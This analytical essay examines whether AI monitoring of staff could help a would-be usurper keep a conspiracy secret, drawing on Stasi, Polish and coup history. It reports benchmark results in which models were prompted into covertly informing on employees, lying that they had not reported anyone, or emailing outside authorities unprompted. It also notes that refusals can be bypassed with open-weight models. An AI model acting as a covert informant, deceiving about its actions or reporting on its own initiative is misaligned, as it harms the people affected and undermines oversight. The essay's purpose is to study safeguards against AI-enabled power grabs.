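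The Stasi arrested people for political reasons, but it preferred quieter methods. A student with the wrong opinions might lose her chance at university, and an employee might never get promoted. Officers also spread stories about their targets with just enough truth to be believable. A critic's relatives often got into trouble too, so speaking out carried a heavier penalty for people who were willing to risk only their own future.

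### Why people stopped confiding in one another

An informer can report things that no access log contains, such as a doubt a friend voiced over dinner and has not yet acted on. Because East Germans could not be sure who the informers were, they also had to be careful around friends who had never met a Stasi officer.

If 1% of the population informs and a dissident sounds out 20 people at random, the chance that at least one is an informer is 18%. But the Stasi didn't spread its informers at random. If one in ten members of the dissident's discussion group informs, and she sounds out 20 of them, the chance rises to 88%. She can't avoid the informers because she doesn't know who they are, so the safest choice is not to start the conversation. The historian Popplewell, whom Lichter and colleagues quote, thought that knowing about the Stasi prevented independent discussion "in all but the smallest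 groups".

This matters for disclosure because many people test their doubts on a colleague before they go to an outsider. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study reported first to someone inside the organization. An insider who can't ask a colleague whether an order seemed odd may never learn enough to recognize a plot, or may assume that everyone else supports it.

However, mistrust hinders leaks less than protests, because a leaker needs to trust only one reporter or official, while thousands of protesters have to find one another and act together. Secret police may therefore fail to stop leaks even where they prevent protests.

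The Stasi eventually failed even against protest. Dissent grew through the 1980s, when the Stasi had more staff than ever, and the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. In the earlier condition for speaking, k (the chance that the punisher will still be in power) probably fell as the crowds grew, so people had less reason to fear what the Stasi had on file about them.

### What the informers did to trust

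Lichter and colleagues tried to measure the damage Stasi surveillance did to trust. The Stasi might have sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the state, so comparing places with many informers to places with few could be misleading. The researchers needed differences in surveillance that were unrelated to the local people.

East Germany was highly centralized, but each Stasi district office decided how to secure its own territory, so some districts recruited far more informers than others. The researchers compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border, which should have been similar in most other ways. To remove the influence of local conditions, they used only the part of each county's informer density that they could predict from the other counties in its district. Before the war, the paired counties had not differed systematically in turnout,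 extremist voting or unemployment.

On average, active informers made up 0.38% of a county's population, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. The researchers linked these figures to a survey that followed East Germans after reunification, using each person's county of residence in 1989. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in informer density.

| Outcome | Change |
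|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.098 standard deviations |
| Reciprocal behaviour, a measure of cooperation | −0.183 standard deviations |
| Interest in politics | −0.261 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | −4.5 percentage points |
| Monthly income | −€84 |

A fall of 0.098 standard deviations is small. It would move a person of average trust to about the 46th percentile. But the survey measured trust in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi closed, and the effect may have been larger while the informers were still at work. The study also compares heavily watched counties with less watched ones, so it can't capture any loss of trust that all East Germans shared.

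The district borders added only a modest contrast in informer density, which weakens the design. Density differed by an average of 0.149 percentage points between neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border, and by 0.121 points between neighbours in the same district. A zealous district office probably also tapped more phones and harassed more people, so the results describe the effect of the Stasi as a whole better than the effect of informers alone. They support the historians' view that surveillance damaged trust, but don't show how many people kept a secret because of it.

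### More officers and more protest in Poland

In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) used declassified records to count secret police officers in the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region in southern Poland. They compared these counts with 276 protests organized under the banner of Solidarity, the independent trade union, between 1980 and 1986. Each additional officer in a municipality was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest, which at first seems to show that surveillance backfires.

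Hager and Krakowski also looked at a quieter form of resistance. The regime expected citizens to do unpaid work on Saturdays, but many signed the attendance list and did no work. The researchers treated a low value of work per person as a sign of sabotage. Each additional officer was associated with 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage.

Police go where they expect trouble, so places with more surveillance might have had more protest anyway. To get around this, Hager and Krakowski used the Catholic priests whom the secret police had recruited as spies, mostly in the 1950s. The Church decided where priests served, usually to fill a vacancy, so a town got a corruptible priest more or less by chance. These priests then helped recruit more informers. If towns with spy priests had more protest decades later, surveillance was probably the cause.

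The original article reported that officers increased protest. In a correction published under the same title, Hager and Krakowski (2024) explain that they had mistakenly included their control variables in only one of the two stages of the calculation. With the controls in both stages, the estimated effect of an officer on protest fell from 0.154 to 0.038 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.050. More officers were associated with more protest, but it is uncertain whether they caused any of it, because the true effect could plausibly be zero or as large as the simple association of 0.09. The effect on sabotage remained after the correction and became slightly stronger.

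Interviews and testimonies from dissidents help explain how informers might have provoked resistance. In 62 testimonies, anger was the emotion most closely associated with surveillance. Suspicion also gave people a reason to resist openly, because that was the best way to prove they weren't informers. A new union leader at the Katowice steelworks, whom colleagues suspected after he met the management, publicly demanded that the factory's Communist Party management resign. One student group in Katowice displayed its members' names on noticeboards, which left informers with less to find out. In reports from the time, police admitted that this made informers at the university less useful.

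Hager and Krakowski attribute the fall in sabotage to discipline among protesters, who didn't want to give the regime an excuse for violence. But their sabotage figures cover 1975 to 1979, and Solidarity was founded in 1980. They acknowledge the mismatch and show that places with more protest in the 1980s had also protested more in the 1970s. They also give reasons to doubt that fear was the main cause, such as the same pattern appearing where officers had no instructions to monitor sabotage. Fear could still be part of the explanation. Leaking resembles shirking more than a strike, since one person can do it alone and hope to escape notice, so the fall in sabotage suggests that leak hunting may deter leaks.

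Hager and Krakowski think surveillance provokes resistance when it is open, comprehensive and continuous. They speculate that digital surveillance might provoke less resistance, because people notice it less, can avoid some of it by staying offline, and don't have to wonder which neighbour is the informer.

### Punishing a few instead of paying everyone

Digital surveillance may also change how rulers treat people who cause no trouble. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) argues that a dictator who can't tell who truly opposes him has to keep the whole population content, for instance with better public services. Once surveillance lets him identify his opponents, he can save money by arresting a few people and spending less on the rest.

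Xu tested this in China, where counties adopted digital surveillance systems at different times. He compared changes in counties that had adopted them with changes in counties that hadn't yet. After adoption, counties spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods, so even citizens who never thought of protesting could end up worse off.

A usurper has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If he can't tell which of his 52 accomplices are wavering, he may have to promise all of them money or high office. If he can identify the five who are, he can save his best offers for them. Arrest is less useful to him than to the Chinese state, because a disaffected accomplice knows enough to bring him down, whereas an activist in prison usually knows nothing that could bring down the government.

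### Who watches the secret police?

A ruler also has to fear the people who spy for him. According to Greitens, dictators face a "coercive dilemma". A dictator who wants to prevent a coup should divide his security forces into rival agencies and staff them from a narrow, loyal group, so that no single chief can overthrow him. But a single agency that recruits widely would protect him better from popular unrest, because it can collect and combine information more effectively. He can't do both fully, so he has to decide which threat he fears more.

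East Germany and Taiwan chose a unified security service, while Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines kept several competing ones. Poor information made repression bloodier, because agents who couldn't identify opponents hurt people less selectively. Greitens told the Weatherhead East Asian Institute that violence fell in Taiwan during the 1950s but rose steadily under Marcos. In a review for H-Diplo, a forum for scholars of international history, Joseph Wright objected that she treats the dictator as the only one making choices, when security chiefs can see that he wants to weaken them and may act first.

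Rival teams of watchers take up many of the places in a plotter's circle. In the earlier example, 20 watchers left 32 places in a circle of 52. A second team of 20 to check on the first would leave only 12. Relying on one team would keep those 20 places free but let its chief decide what the plotter hears.

Thomson, in *Bureaucratic Politics of Authoritarian Repression*, studied a reorganization in communist Poland that duplicated security headquarters and created more senior posts. He argues that such changes affect how much surveillance an agency can carry out, because they alter officers' prospects of promotion. *Watching the Watchers*, a comparison of six communist regimes, describes how agencies built to neutralize a ruler's rivals could themselves become disloyal.

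### How plotters recruit when others are watching

De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, studied rulers who set up presidential guards, armed police or militias to balance the regular army. Coup attempts were more likely to fail where such forces existed. But creating a new one raised the risk of an attempt soon afterwards, apparently because officers resented losing power and wanted to act before it was too late.

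Rival forces also make recruitment harder, since a plotter who needs help from three services must approach strangers in two of them. Plotters can avoid some of this difficulty by recruiting very few people in advance. Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014) and concluded that most soldiers mainly want to avoid a civil war and be on the winning side. So a small group can seize a radio station, announce that it has already won, and hope that everyone else goes along.

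If Singh is right, a coup may need many accomplices for only a few hours, once secrecy no longer matters. Better surveillance of accomplices would then add less to the danger than the earlier model suggests. It would matter more for plots that can't rely on a sudden bluff, such as a gradual takeover of courts, elections and ministries.

### The plot of 20 July 1944

The best-known plot against Hitler combined a small informed core with many more people who didn't know they were taking part in a coup. Claus von Stauffenberg, a staff officer in Germany's Reserve Army, left a bomb under a table at Hitler's headquarters. His fellow plotters in Berlin then issued orders under Valkyrie, an official plan for putting down unrest, which they had adapted for a coup. Soldiers began to seal off the government district, believing they were defending the state. Their battalion commander changed sides when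 he heard Hitler's voice on the telephone and realized Hitler had survived the bomb.

The regime later executed about 200 people over the plot to kill Hitler. If all 200 had known of it for a year, and each had a 1% chance of disclosing it in that time, the chance that nobody would disclose it was only 13%. Many of them joined late or knew little, so the real risk was lower. Even so, the core of the conspiracy survived several failed attempts on Hitler's life, despite a police force that tortured suspects.

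The plotters helped keep their plans secret by recruiting relatives, friends and officers they had served with. People who refused to join often kept quiet too. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein turned down an approach in 1943 but didn't report the officer who made it. The plotters also had allies in the security services, including Arthur Nebe, the head of the criminal police, and Hans Oster, a senior officer in military intelligence.

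The Gestapo came close to exposing Hans Oster's plot against Hitler more than once. In April 1943, investigators looking into currency offences arrested one of Oster's colleagues. Oster lost his post, but the investigators didn't uncover the plan for a coup. Agents didn't find some of the group's most incriminating files until September 1944, two months after the bomb attack on Hitler.

An informer did expose one branch of the plot. In June 1944 Julius Leber and Adolf Reichwein, two Social Democrats working with Stauffenberg, met leaders of the communist underground in Berlin to ask for their support. One man on the communist side was reporting to the Gestapo, which arrested Reichwein on July 4 and Leber the next day. The conspirators were exposed when they approached people they did not know. The arrests gave Stauffenberg another reason to hurry, since either man might talk under interrogation.

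Iraqi agents had more success in 1996, when they infiltrated an exile group planning a coup against Saddam Hussein with the CIA's support. That June they arrested more than a hundred people, many of them officers, and the regime executed dozens. By Greitens's figures, Iraq and the Gestapo both had far fewer staff per inhabitant than the Stasi, but one well-placed informer can be more useful against a plot than thousands who have no access to it.

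These cases can't show how often informers succeed, because an officer who thought about a coup but was too frightened to mention it left no record.

### When the plotters control the surveillance

These services mostly protected rulers against plotters, whereas a would-be usurper would use surveillance to protect a plot. Before he takes power, he has much less power to silence insiders than the Stasi had. He can't openly threaten people for revealing a plan he denies having, and an insider who distrusts him can still go to the government, the courts or the press. East Germans had no independent institutions to turn to at home. The Stasi is a better guide to what he could do after taking power.

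Human watchers would add their own dangers. A watcher who learns of the plot can sell it to the government, demand a larger reward, or invent traitors to look useful. Some work for both sides, as Yevno Azef did when he was a paid informer for the Russian secret police while running the assassination wing of the Socialist Revolutionary Party. In 1904 his group killed the interior minister, who oversaw the police that employed Azef. Software that replaced such people would have no career to advance and could not be bribed, although whoever controlled it might be ambitious or corruptible.

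The Soviet coup of August 1991 is a rare case in which the plotters controlled the secret police. Vladimir Kryuchkov, one of their leaders, was head of the KGB, which had been tapping the phones of Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, and Boris Yeltsin, his main rival. This surveillance did not let Kryuchkov make his own men obey. The coup collapsed in three days, partly because members of the KGB's special forces refused to storm the parliament building where Yeltsin was resisting.

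It also didn't keep the plotters' intentions entirely secret. Jack Matlock, then the US ambassador, later described a visit in June 1991 from Gavriil Popov, the mayor of Moscow. Popov assumed the room was bugged, so he chatted about other things while writing on a sheet of paper that people were planning a coup against Gorbachev. When Matlock wrote back to ask who was behind it, Popov listed four names, including Kryuchkov's. He may have meant an attempt that same week to shift presidential powers to the prime minister, rather than the August coup. Washington passed the warning to Gorbachev, who didn't take it seriously.

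## Could AI monitoring let a would-be usurper keep a larger circle silent?

A plotter who hires people to watch his accomplices has to tell the watchers his secret or risk their working it out. A language model could do the same reading with far fewer people involved. The worry that this would let a would-be usurper take in more accomplices rests on five premises:

- He controls the monitoring.
- AI can read everything his staff write at low cost.
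- He can act on what it finds before a disclosure gets out.
- The AI systems that do the watching won't disclose the plot.
- A larger circle of people is still useful to him.

### Who controls the monitoring

A chief executive can tell the security department to search staff messages and call it a leak hunt. A head of government can appoint people who will do it for him. A colonel who plots against his superiors can't do this because they control the monitoring, and every improvement to it makes his circle easier to find. He would need an ally inside the system, as the plotters of July 1944 had in the German security services. Better AI monitoring should therefore make coups from below harder and seizures of power from the top easier.

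Top leaders are also the greater worry in established democracies. In episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researcher Tom Davidson contrasts military coups with executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on his power one by one. He thinks mature democracies are fairly safe from military coups but less safe from executive ones, citing Venezuela and Hungary. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most advanced systems) as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI.

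Even a chief executive can monitor only his own staff, and a plot to take over a country needs people elsewhere. In the earlier example, a plotter who accepts a 10% risk of exposure over two years has to keep his accomplices' combined leak rate below about 5.3% a year. Suppose 30 of them work for him and monitoring has cut their leak rate to 0.1% a year each, or 3% combined. If outsiders still leak at 1% a year each, he can add only two. A head of government can monitor more people, since his agencies employ soldiers, police and officials, and some of those agencies can legally tap telephones.

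### Reading everything at low cost

A plotter wouldn't need AI to watch only the 52 members of the earlier circle. If each of them sends and receives 10,000 words a day, five full-time readers could keep up. But a list of the monitored accounts is also a list of the plotters, and anyone who saw it might ask what those people had in common. Monitoring everybody would be safer. With 10,000 employees, that means 100 million words a day, which would take nearly a thousand human readers. At the price assumed earlier, a language model could read them for about $500 a day.

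*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham et al., 2026) tested whether ordinary AI assistants could do this kind of work. Its benchmark, SurveilBench, contains 330 fictional workplace scenarios in companies, education and police forces. Each is a folder of ten documents and a list of contacts. In 303 of the folders, half the documents hold evidence of something an employer or regulator might want to know, ranging from a concealed safety hazard to an employee's job search or political views. In the other 27, nothing is wrong. The researchers asked ten language models to summarize each folder and gave them tools for sending email and writing files.

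To turn the assistants into informants, the researchers had one model rewrite another's standing instructions over a few rounds, aiming for more correct reports and fewer false ones. This cost less than $12, and the whole evaluation cost about $600, or a few cents per folder.

The 108 scenarios about personal matters are the closest to a plotter's problem, because they include signs of disloyalty and dissent. With the rewritten instructions, Grok 4.3 reported 46% of these cases to someone inside the organization, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 84%, and three other models fell in between. An employee would have had little reason to suspect anything, since in the scenarios about public harm, the assistant's summaries scored less than two points lower out of 100 when it also emailed someone.

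The researchers also acted out an example on their own Slack. In it, a PhD student uses Claude Cowork, an assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, and the student's adviser controls its settings. When the student asks for a summary of outstanding tasks, the assistant finds a job offer in the files and tells the adviser, because of a hidden instruction to report information on career growth.

The task would be harder in a real office, where evidence would make up less than half of a mailbox and a careful insider may put nothing in writing. The benchmark is also a weak test of false alarms. Most models reported none of the 27 harmless folders, but the researchers had used those folders to tune the instructions. Even with new folders, 27 would be too few to estimate how many innocent people a model would accuse in a large workforce.

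Reading at this scale is therefore already cheap enough, at least for what people write on their employer's systems. It is less certain how much a plotter would learn from it.

### Acting before a disclosure gets out

Software can hold back an email for the few seconds it takes a model to read it, but to prevent a conversation in a car park, the plotter has to notice days or weeks earlier that someone is wavering. Some insiders would give him that much warning, since half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study first raised their concerns inside the organization.

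The plotter then has to do something about the insider. Dismissing her would be risky because she would still know the secret, so he might do better to offer her money or move her to a pleasant job where she learns nothing new. A chief executive can order a transfer without giving a reason, but a plotter lower down may need his own superior's approval. Whoever carries out the decision may also wonder why he made it.

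Suppose that monitoring detects a share d of the members who are about to speak, and that the plotter stops a share a of those. The leak rate then falls from p to

p × (1 − d × a)

Suppose a would-be usurper stops 80% of the people he detects and starts from a leak rate of 1%. If he detected would-be speakers as often as Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported personal matters (46% and 84%), the rate would fall to about 0.63% and 0.33%, respectively. The largest circle he could keep silent would grow from five people to eight and 16, respectively. To keep 52 people silent, he would have to detect about 95% of would-be speakers and stop about 95% of those. These figures are only illustrative, because spotting a job search in a folder of documents is easier than spotting a decision to leak that someone has told no one about.

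Monitoring could also deter members from trying to speak, which doesn't require the plotter to act in time. But deterrence is weak when disclosure may remove the person who would punish it. On present evidence, this premise limits the argument most. AI could plausibly double or triple the size of a safe circle, but a tenfold increase would require near-perfect detection and a reliable way to silence people once the plotter has found them.

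### Whether the AI watchers would keep the secret

Like human watchers, AI models sometimes disclose information even without being asked. Jeong and colleagues first ran SurveilBench with general instructions to act according to their values, which didn't mention reporting. Six of the ten models reported something in at least a few runs. GLM 5.1 did so in more than 35% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%.

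Gemini 3.1 Pro also reported the monitoring itself. It inferred from its instructions that the employer was watching its staff, and treated that as misconduct. In 36% of the runs about personal matters, it emailed a government body about the surveillance. Some of the emails went to addresses that weren't on the contact list, including one for a state civil rights office. Such reports would be very damaging to a plotter. But the model did not reliably protect employees either, since in 61% of the same runs it told a government body about the employee's private behaviour. The other models seldom reported the employer.

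A plotter couldn't easily predict from a single test what a model would do. The table shows how often four models, without rewritten instructions, emailed a government body about serious public harm in four sets of test cases. WhistleBench and SnitchBench are earlier tests with only a handful of scenarios each. The last column uses adapted emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

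| Model | SurveilBench | WhistleBench | SnitchBench | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20% | 83% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 52% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 20% | 89% | 14% |

Software that reads the plotters' messages every day could disclose them on any of those days, so even a small daily risk would add up. If the risk were 0.1% a day, the chance of at least one disclosure in two years would be about 52%.

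But the plotter can remove most of this risk. With the rewritten instructions, nine of the ten models reported between 75% and 97% of the cases, mostly to the recipients the instructions called for, while GPT 5.4 mini reported less than 20%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reported personal matters to people inside the organization. The researchers had tuned the instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, so a plotter might not have to repeat the work for each new model.

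He can also make the models lie about their reports. When the researchers asked four models whether they had contacted anyone, all four answered truthfully every time. After the researchers added an instruction to reply that all data had been handled according to policy, the models admitted fewer than 10% of their reports.

A simpler precaution is to give the model no way to contact anybody. SurveilBench's assistants could send email, but a program that only scores messages and saves the results to one file can't contact a regulator. The usurper also doesn't have to tell the model about the plot. The model could be told to flag unhappy employees who may be talking to reporters, an instruction that would look the same in an ordinary leak hunt. Telling it to look for mentions of the plot would be riskier, since that would put the secret in writing.

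If the plotter rents a model over the internet, the company that runs it may notice what he is doing. He can avoid this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. SurveilBench included three such models, and all three were among the nine that became effective informants. He would still need somebody to maintain the system, and that person might become curious. So AI could probably replace most of the 20 watchers in the earlier example, but perhaps not the last one or two.

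None of the tests quite matches a coup. The rewritten instructions told the models to report serious public harm to outside bodies, but a usurper would want them to conceal it. A model that readily informs on an employee looking for another job might still refuse to help after reading plans to seize a parliament.

### Whether a larger circle would still be useful

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Anthropic observes that people who seize power illegitimately "have needed the cooperation of many people", such as soldiers and officials, and fail when enough of those people refuse. Anthropic worries that advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's work.

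Davidson and colleagues develop the same idea in detail. Robots that replaced soldiers could be built to obey one person, and AI systems could replace officials who might have refused an order. An AI company's leader could develop new weapons without human engineers who might expose the project. The circle would then shrink, leaving a usurper few people to silence. He might eventually replace even his loyal supporters. An accomplice who understands this has a strong reason to expose the plot while she is still needed.

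To seize power without many helpers, a plotter would need AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, and governments and armies would have to be using it already. Software that can read messages has arrived well before robots that can replace an army. Better monitoring would be most useful to a plotter in the years between, when he would still need many people.

Using AI to monitor helpers and using it to replace them could also reinforce each other, so monitoring can be dangerous without producing a huge conspiracy. Suppose a plot has 200 jobs that each need an informed and willing helper, whether a person or an AI. If the plotter can trust only five people, AI has to do the other 195 jobs. If monitoring lets him include 16 people, AI has to do 184, and the plot becomes feasible slightly sooner. If it lets him include 52, AI has to do only 148, and the plot becomes feasible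 sooner still.

Some plots may need only a small circle. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. It predicts that a company would at first hide such a system from the public, and that only a few dozen people would judge whether it was safe. Their leaders could then use it to take power. A few dozen is well above the five people the earlier plotter could risk without monitoring, but very good monitoring might allow that many. The essay also expects security teams to use AI to watch the company's network and work out who might be leaking. This is a forecast, and the author calls the policy proposals tentative, but OpenAI reportedly already has an AI tool for tracing leaks.

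The people involved may not begin as plotters. Davidson and colleagues think a leader would most plausibly start by seeking a moderate amount of power. Early helpers would then have nothing dramatic to disclose, and by the time they did, the leader might have AI that could do their jobs.

### False leaks and discredited warnings

A usurper could try to make sure nobody believes an insider who speaks, instead of keeping everyone silent. He could plant false stories about secret plots or alarming AI breakthroughs and let reporters find out that they are untrue. A real insider's story would then sound like the false ones. Language models make such stories easy to write and can produce forged memos to support them.

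For example, a newspaper might receive five such warnings in a year, one of them true, and have enough reporters to check ten. It can check all five, so it will check the true one. If the plotter adds 45 false warnings and the editors can't tell which is true, the chance that they check the true one falls to 20%.

This method works without any monitoring, and the plotter doesn't need to know who might talk. It also makes an insider's disclosure less likely to bring the plotters down, so they are more likely to be around to punish her. This affects her decision whether to talk, and could make tracing and deterrence more effective.

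False stories are risky for the plotter because they draw attention to the subject. A reporter who traces one back to him has found a real scandal, and a rumour of a coup may lead to an inspection. A true warning can also contain details that others can check, such as the date a certain unit will move. Warnings about a secret AI system are harder to check, because exaggerated claims about AI are common and outsiders can't examine the system. False leaks would probably work best against these warnings, although this is conjecture rather than a record of what plotters have done.

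*Training AGI in Secret* describes another way to make an insider's warning ineffective. The leaders of an AI project could tell the president about it early and say that national security requires secrecy. If an employee later took her fears to the White House, which is a proper channel, the president would see her as a traitor, and his officials could suppress her story or discredit her.

### Monitoring that no executive can direct alone

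The most direct countermeasure is to take sole control of the monitoring away from the people at the top. An organization could require that two officials with different superiors approve any search of staff messages. The system could also send a record of each search and its terms to an inspector outside the organization. A leader who wanted to find critics would then have to give a false reason in writing to someone he couldn't dismiss.

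Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that AI companies make their information security robust even against their own senior executives. They mainly want to stop a leader from using a model without its safeguards or tampering with the next model, but the same principle also applies to staff monitoring.

These controls would slow the hunt for a real spy. More people would know who was under suspicion, and one of them might warn the suspect. The inspector's records would be valuable to foreign intelligence services. Two approvers also give little protection if the chief executive appoints both, so at least one needs to be independent, such as a judge or someone chosen by a legislature.

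Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that one person can't remove some safeguards alone, and that others are harder to drop once they are working well. Abolishing an outside inspector would also warn everyone without any insider having to speak.

### Models that refuse to help

AI developers can train their models to turn down this kind of work. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs and to refuse to take part, even when the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also sets an absolute rule against helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy. The rule doesn't require Claude to expose or prevent a coup.

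This describes what Anthropic wants, and the company admits that legitimacy can be difficult to judge. Anthropic tells Claude to consider whether the process is fair, whether the person gaining power answers to courts or voters, and whether the action depends on concealment. A model given only a batch of staff messages and a request to flag possible leakers has little information on any of these. The absolute rule applies only to flagrant cases, and a competent plotter would avoid making a flagrant request.

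SurveilBench supports this concern. Jeong and colleagues note that Anthropic's own tests found high refusal rates on harmful tasks, including surveillance. Yet both Claude models in their study became informants once given the rewritten instructions. OpenAI's service blocked 35 of the 303 reportable scenarios, but the blocked scenarios varied too much for the researchers to tell whether surveillance was the reason.

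Stricter refusals would obstruct legitimate work. A bank that monitors its traders and an agency looking for a spy both need software that searches messages for signs of misconduct. A plotter whose request is refused can also switch to an open-weight model.

Developers could go further and let models report what they find. A plotter would then have to worry that any assistant in the building might report him. But false reports would far outnumber true ones. If 100,000 organizations used an assistant that wrongly accused one employer in a thousand each year, regulators would receive 100 false reports annually, perhaps alongside one true one. The false reports would make the true one hard to pick out, much as a campaign of false leaks would. A model that refuses and tells the user why does less damage when it is wrong.

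### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for employees of AI companies. The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on May 15, 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors. It would cover reports of security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law in developing or using AI, and a company's failure to deal properly with a specific danger to the public.

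According to a summary in Legisletter's *S. 1792*, employees could go to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay. The protection would apparently not cover disclosures to a newspaper.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have backed the bill. It also says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourages people from speaking. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

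The next Congress may be more willing to regulate AI, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The states may move faster, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California already protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks. A separate federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It would also make the developers of the largest models submit to review by independent verification organizations.

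Legal protection would help most with ordinary wrongdoing, where the employer will survive the disclosure and a court can make it pay. Double back pay means less to an insider who expects the plotters to control the courts within a year. It could still encourage someone to report an early, ambiguous sign, such as an unexplained order to search staff messages, before she has any reason to fear for her life. However, an employee could also claim protection for revealing a legitimate secret. Protecting only disclosures to designated officials reduces that risk, but leaves an insider unprotected if those officials are part of the plot.

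### Talking to outside verifiers in person

If AI reads everything employees write, they need a way to report a plot without writing anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes ways countries could check one another's compliance with rules on AI. Some use devices in or near the chips, but these are meant for projects with thousands of chips running for months, and a plotter could read his staff's messages with far fewer chips. The others, including whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, rely on people. They need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

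For this reason, interviews should work best against large circles. Suppose an outside verifier interviews a random 5% of a 10,000-person workforce every three months, each person alone and with no phones in the room. Over two years, a circle of 52 plotters would face about 21 interviews. If each interview had a 5% chance of producing a disclosure, the chance of at least one disclosure would be about 66%. A circle of five would face only about two interviews and a 10% chance. A plotter who used monitoring to expand his circle would lose much of the benefit.

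Random selection also protects the person who speaks up. If she had to ask for a meeting, the building's entry records would show that she attended. When 500 people attend because the verifier chose them, attendance doesn't show who spoke up. The verifier should also avoid acting in a way that points to one interview, a problem that Chassang and Padró i Miquel address with random inspections.

This would require 500 interviews every three months, and a new group of outsiders would hear about sensitive work. Foreign spies would try to recruit the verifiers. A government could also turn the interviews into loyalty tests. Baker and colleagues warn that better lie detection technology would be open to abuse, and that verification in general could concentrate information and power. Interviewers who work for several independent bodies would be harder to capture, but more of them would know the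 organization's secrets.

### The conflict with security against theft and sabotage

An AI company can't simply stop monitoring its staff, because rivals and foreign governments want to steal its models, and an employee with access to the training code could sabotage one. She could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it advances one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone. Davidson and colleagues regard secret loyalties as a main route to a coup, and want strong information security partly to prevent them. But the records that would expose such tampering could also help a chief executive find the employee who reported him. The case of Nathan Laatsch showed that the people who run the monitoring need to be monitored too.

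A company can avoid some of this conflict by monitoring what people do to its most valuable systems instead of what they say. Without reading anyone's messages, it can require two people to approve any change to the training code and limit how much data leaves its network. The weights of a large model, the numbers that store what it has learned, can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a data limit can make them harder to steal without blocking a one-sentence warning about a plot.

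The method for training a better AI model may fit in a paragraph. To stop an employee from sending it to a rival, the company has to inspect ordinary text. Software that can detect the method in an email could also detect a complaint about the chief executive.

*Training AGI in Secret* suggests that companies keep fewer secrets. They would still keep their weights secret, but they would publish what their best systems can do, let outside researchers test those systems, and allow employees to criticize safety plans in public without permission. Monitors would then have less reason to read what staff say. Hostile groups would learn about new capabilities sooner, but the essay argues that rival governments would know anyway, since Soviet spies learned more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. That single example doesn't show that less capable adversaries would find out too.

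A company could also exempt messages to a named regulator from inspection. This would add little risk of theft, because a spy could exploit it only with a helper inside the regulator's office. But the system would have to keep no record of who used the exemption, because a plotter who saw that an accomplice had written to a regulator would suspect him even without reading the message.
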